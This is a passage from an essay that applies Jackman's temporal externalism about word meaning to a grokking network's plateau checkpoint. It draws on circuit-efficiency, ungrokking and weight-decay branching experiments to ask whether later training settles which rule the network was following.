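*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman, 1999) adapts two cases from a 1982 paper by the philosopher Mark Wilson. In one, an isolated people called the Druids live on an island where the only flying things are birds. Their beliefs about what they call "aves" fit "bird" and "flying thing" equally well. One day a Druid named Edwin sees an aeroplane in the sky and calls it an ave. When it lands, he concludes that not all aves are alive, and he believes he meant "flying thing" all along. If he had first seen the plane on the ground, he would have denied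 that it was an ave and believed he had always meant "bird".

In the other case, which is real, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" around 1820 for a type of zebra from Kenya. A few years later they named a different-looking type, from what is now Zimbabwe, "Chapman's zebra". They discovered only afterwards that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. Jackman argues that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. The Zimbabwean animals don't have striped feet. So if someone said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet, the remark is true given how naturalists went on to use the name, but would have been false if they had applied it to the whole species.

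Jackman reports that Wilson himself thought an interpreter should go only by what could reasonably be extrapolated from the community's practice at the time. Wilson did not conclude that later events fix earlier meanings, and suggested that "ave" at first referred partly to birds and partly to flying things.

Jackman does draw the stronger conclusion, known as temporal externalism. Many philosophers already accept that a name's past use, or its use by other people, helps fix what a speaker means by it. Jackman argues that a practice that extends into the past also extends into the future, since we are part of the future's past, and that ending it at the speaker's latest remark would be arbitrary.

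He also holds that a later meaning can apply to earlier remarks only if it keeps enough of the speakers' firmly held beliefs and uses, and no rival meaning keeps significantly more. "Girl" once applied to boys as well, and people who used it that way weren't making a mistake, because the word has since changed its meaning. Jackman's later *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* adds that a change counts only if speakers make it for epistemic reasons, not practical ones.

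### The saved file does not change

Training after epoch 9,000 did not change the weights saved at that epoch. For each pair, those weights produce the same 113 logits they would have produced if training had stopped at epoch 9,001. This is the main objection to using later training to decide which rule the checkpoint followed.

Jackman answers a similar worry by arguing that later events can make a description of the past true without causing anything in the past. If John buys a lottery ticket and his number comes up five days later, we can truly say that he bought the winning ticket, although the draw did nothing to the ticket. Similarly, the plateau checkpoint was about 400 epochs away from a steep fall in held-out loss, and this was true only because of what happened next.

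So some descriptions of the checkpoint do depend on its future. But to say that the rule was present and that the checkpoint used it is to say something about how its weights produced its logits, and that can't depend on later events any more than the ink on John's ticket can. We also wanted the rule to explain the checkpoint's answers. If the network answered 45 to (15, 30) at epoch 9,000, something in its weights then explains why.

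The comparison with Edwin also fails on Jackman's own terms. Edwin had never classified a plane, so either meaning fitted everything he had said. The checkpoint, however, already gives an answer to every pair. If its held-out accuracy was below 10%, it had to change more than 8,000 answers to compute addition, while a rival rule, the table it was already computing, required no changes. By Jackman's limit, this looks like a change of rule, as with "girl". A defender could reply that only the 3,830 training answers count as firmly held. Those answers fit addition, but they also fit every other table that matches addition on the training pairs.

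Edwin also belongs to a community whose members think they are using the same words over time, and Jackman's argument relies on that understanding. A network whose only inputs are two numbers and an equals sign has no obvious counterpart to this.

One version of temporal externalism avoids some of these difficulties by relying on present facts. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, which is critical of temporal externalism as a whole, discusses a 2020 proposal by Jussi Haukioja. He bases the view on a speaker's present disposition to re-evaluate her use of a word if she learned how her community would come to use it, whether or not she ever learns this. For the checkpoint, the equivalent would be a disposition to change in a particular way under further training. That is a fact about the weights at epoch 9,000 together with the training procedure, and what later happens is only one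 piece of evidence about it. On this version, addition would already be settled at epoch 9,000 rather than settled by later training.

### One checkpoint with several futures

Jackman uses "settled" in nearly the same sense as we do for the network. A word's meaning is settled at a moment if the word has that meaning in every possible history that includes that moment. If only one future is possible, everything is settled from the start. A training run comes close to this, because the data, the settings and the exact rounding of every calculation fix the outcome from epoch 0.

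The claim is informative only if it specifies which ways of continuing training count. Addition could be settled if training continues unchanged or with slightly different weight decay, but not if the data changes. If researchers may relabel the training pairs arbitrarily, no rule is settled at any epoch.

Suppose we copy the plateau checkpoint, then keep training one copy on addition and train the other on subtraction. If both copies learn their tasks and later training determines the earlier rule, the checkpoint was following both rules at epoch 9,000. Yet the rules give different answers, since modulo 113, 70 + 50 is 7 and 70 − 50 is 20. We could count only the training that Nanda and colleagues ran, but we would need a reason to favour that run, and there is none in the weights.

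Jackman considers the similar case of a community that splits in two and develops one word in incompatible directions. He argues that a practice doesn't keep its identity through a split, so neither group may read its own meaning back into what their ancestors said. A merely possible split doesn't prevent a community from doing so. This answer is reasonable for languages, which seldom split so neatly, but anyone can split a checkpoint by copying a file. If Jackman's answer applied here, a student who downloaded the saved weights today and trained them on subtraction would make it false that the network had been following addition in the original run.

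### Why a smaller training set can lead away from addition

The subtraction case replaces the labels, so it may seem unfair. There is a less drastic way to change the outcome, which is to take correct examples away. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, worked out why this should happen and then tested it. Training in their account minimizes

$$\text{error on the training pairs} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

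where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α is the strength of weight decay. Larger logits for the right answers reduce the error, but they usually need larger weights, which increase the other term. A circuit is more *efficient* than another if it produces equally large logits with smaller weights. When a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit both get the training pairs right, training can still lower the total by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

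"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" proposes that grokking needs a generalizing circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. The paper tests whether these conditions are enough with a simulation that combines two fixed lookup tables, one correct on every input and the other correct only on the training inputs. Training could adjust only how much each table contributed to the output. When the fully correct table needed half as much weight as the other for the same output and its contribution grew more slowly at first, held-out loss fell late, as in grokking. When it needed twice as much, held-out loss never fell. When both contributions grew equally quickly, held-out loss fell without a delay.

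The size of the training set matters because a memorizing circuit has to store each new pair, whereas a generalizing circuit already gets new pairs right. As an invented example, suppose the angle method needs 600 units of weight to reach a certain confidence, however many pairs there are, and memorizing needs half a unit per pair. With 500 pairs, memorizing needs 250 units, which is less than the angle method needs. With 3,830 pairs, it needs 1,915 units, more than three times as much as the angle method. The two need the same amount of weight at 1,200 pairs, which would be the *critical dataset size*.

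Varma and colleagues compared memorizing and adding networks, using one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on large shares of the addition table, which made them rely almost entirely on addition. On average, as the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits, while the adding networks did not. Results varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed smaller weights for the same logits than some of the adding networks.

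### Grokking in reverse

If this account is right, a network that has learned to add should stop adding when its training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until every answer was correct, then continued training on a subset. They tried seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, or 3% to 12% of the total, with ten random starts for each size.

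With the smallest sets, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, even though no new example had contradicted addition and the networks still got every remaining training pair right. With sets of around 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks ended at about 70% accuracy. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, as Varma and colleagues had predicted, because it penalizes the weights of both circuits alike. They also found ungrokking in many of nine other tasks, including other modular arithmetic and combining permutations.

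Varma and colleagues predicted less confidently that networks trained from scratch near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits. To look for this *semi-grokking*, they trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly ended with intermediate accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. In one run with 1,532 pairs, held-out accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Much later, the held-out loss in that run rose again for reasons they could not identify.

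These results are a problem for the view that later training settles which rule a network was following earlier. A training run has no natural end, so someone has to choose which later rule counts. On this view, the 1,532-pair network would have been half an adder if the researchers had stopped at 10 million epochs, but was a complete adder because they continued. The problem is worse for a network that ungrokked. It answered all 12,769 pairs correctly before anyone removed any from its training data, and it would be absurd to say that it hadn't been adding then because of what it did afterwards. Jackman could answer that the network changed rules when it came to rely on a list of answers, so the later rule doesn't apply to the past. But in that case, the network's state before the change decides which rule it was following, and later training doesn't.

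Ungrokking starts from a network that already generalizes, so it is not quite the branching experiment needed for the plateau checkpoint. If the same account applies there, a copy of the checkpoint trained on only 400 of its 3,830 pairs should never start adding, or should not continue to. The original went on to add, so the same checkpoint would again lead to two different outcomes, this time with no labels changed.

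A set of intermediate size might be more informative. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs ended at roughly 70% accuracy, while networks that had already learned to add reached the same accuracy with less than half as many pairs. The starting weights can therefore affect where training ends, which is why Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept. Some of the gap might also come from networks that hadn't finished training. A researcher could still train three networks on the same 1,000 pairs: a fresh one, the finished modulo-113 network and the plateau checkpoint. If the checkpoint ended up close to the finished network and far from the fresh one, that would be evidence that its circuit was already strong enough at epoch 9,000 to affect the outcome. This evidence would come only from comparing the three networks.

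Varma and colleagues' account depends on weight decay, but grokking sometimes occurs without it, so they suspect that some other pressure toward small or simple solutions can have the same effect. In an ordinary grokking run, they found that the generalizing circuit was contributing more to the right answer than the memorizing one by about step 1,500, some 2,000 steps before held-out loss began to fall. They warn that their method of separating the two circuits tends to attribute some memorized answers to the generalizing circuit, so the true interval may have been shorter.

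### Brief changes to weight decay

Yiming Lin and Yuxuan Wang branched training runs from the plateau on a very large scale in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026). At each starting point, they restored the complete state of the run, including the optimizer's running averages and the random-number generator, and made ten copies. They kept the data the same and changed only the weight decay for 500 epochs, raising it slightly in five copies and lowering it slightly in the other five. They then returned all ten to the original setting and recorded how much earlier or later each one generalized than the undisturbed run.

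The starting points were 25 epochs apart along the plateau. The 70 undisturbed runs provided 23,926 starting points and 239,260 branches. Thirty of the runs were on parity matching, 24 on sparse parity and 16 on addition modulo 67. The largest change in weight decay was 0.25, or 5% of the usual value in parity matching and 12.5% in addition.

Early in the plateau, changes to weight decay had irregular effects. A small increase might speed up generalization while a larger one delayed it. Later, increasing weight decay consistently sped up generalization and decreasing it caused a delay, roughly in proportion to the change. In parity matching, this pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed network reached 90% accuracy, while its held-out answers were still no better than guessing. The overall size of the weights had stayed within about 4% of its starting value for most of the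 plateau, so gradual shrinkage doesn't explain the pattern.

Lin and Wang also asked whether the branches ended up at the same kind of solution. They took each branch when it first reached 95% held-out accuracy, took the undisturbed network at the same level, and mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions. With θ_A and θ_B for the two sets and *L* for held-out loss, the loss barrier is

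$$B=\max_{0\le s\le 1}\Big[L\big((1-s)\theta_A+s\,\theta_B\big)-\big((1-s)L_A+s\,L_B\big)\Big]$$

If the barrier is near zero, the mixtures work about as well as the two networks they came from. A high barrier means at least some of the mixtures work much worse. This can happen when the networks use their neurons in different ways, since averaging the weights of two neurons with different functions may produce a neuron that performs neither function.

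The barriers were higher for early changes and fell toward zero for later ones, although the later changes still affected the timing. In parity matching, the barriers fell at around the time the effects became ordered, but in modular addition they were already low well before then. Lin and Wang compare this to a ball rolling down a valley that gets deeper and narrower. A push near the top can send the ball into another channel, but a push further down only changes when it arrives.

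Runs changed late also had less time to diverge, which could lower the barriers on its own. To check this, Lin and Wang compared changes begun only 500 epochs apart in three of the parity runs and followed each branch for several thousand epochs. The branches from the earlier changes moved in visibly different directions, while those from the later changes mostly overlapped with the undisturbed run.

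### Settled before present

An early branch and the undisturbed run may have learned the same rule even if the barrier between them is high. Lin and Wang compared them only after both had reached 95% held-out accuracy, so in parity matching the two could disagree on at most about 10% of the test pairs. The two runs probably computed nearly the same function in different ways. The function could therefore have been settled long before the details of how it was computed, which also fits 575-lab's two runs with different frequencies.

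There is some evidence that even the function was not always settled. In some of the parity runs, many branches had still not reached 95% accuracy when Lin and Wang stopped at epoch 40,000. They could not calculate a barrier for those branches, so the falling barriers describe only the branches that succeeded. They had also selected which runs to study. Only 177 of 1,000 random starts on parity matching ended with at least 95% accuracy, and they used 30 of the 105 that also had a long plateau and a sharp transition. Their results in that task therefore apply to runs that would have generalized without intervention. They did not screen runs this way in modular addition, where the pattern was also the most consistent.

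At the plateau checkpoint, when the effects became ordered, the researchers found little of the rule in parity matching. In the four runs they checked, restricted loss led held-out loss by only about 50 epochs, and the pattern for matching parities was almost absent from the last hidden layer until about the same time. So the range of likely outcomes seems to have narrowed thousands of epochs before the network contained a measurable version of the rule. Some part of the method may have existed in a form that these measures missed, such as the parity of each number on its own. But if the measures are roughly right, training can come close to settling which rule a network will learn before the network contains that rule.

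These experiments can therefore provide evidence about whether a rule was settled, but can't show that it was present. For the main modulo-113 network, the evidence that the rule was present comes from restricted and excluded loss at epoch 9,000, and would be just as strong if training had stopped there. Lin and Wang's modular addition networks have no attention and use a different modulus, so their results are only indirect evidence about the main network. If it behaved like theirs, a small change in weight decay at epoch 9,000 would have changed when it generalized but not the kind of solution it reached.

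### What later success is evidence for

Later success is weak evidence by itself that the checkpoint contained the rule, because we would expect that success almost as much if the rule were absent. All five of Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked from random weights, so we should expect the network to learn addition by the end of the run whether or not a circuit existed at epoch 9,000.

We can learn from the finished network which trace to look for, but only measurements at epoch 9,000 can show that the trace was already there. When they do, we can say the checkpoint contained an early form of the circuit that later produced the right answers. We can't say it had the finished circuit's accuracy, because the circuit was still improving. Being an adder is a matter of degree, and what happened at epoch 14,000 doesn't make the network at epoch 9,000 any more of one.

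Branching could also show whether the run was building on that trace. A researcher could erase the five circles from the embedding of one copy of the checkpoint, erase five unused frequencies from another, and train both on the original pairs. If the copy without its circles took thousands of epochs longer to generalize than the other copy, the early circles were contributing to the later success. Even then, the circuit might have been too weak at epoch 9,000 to decide a single held-out answer.
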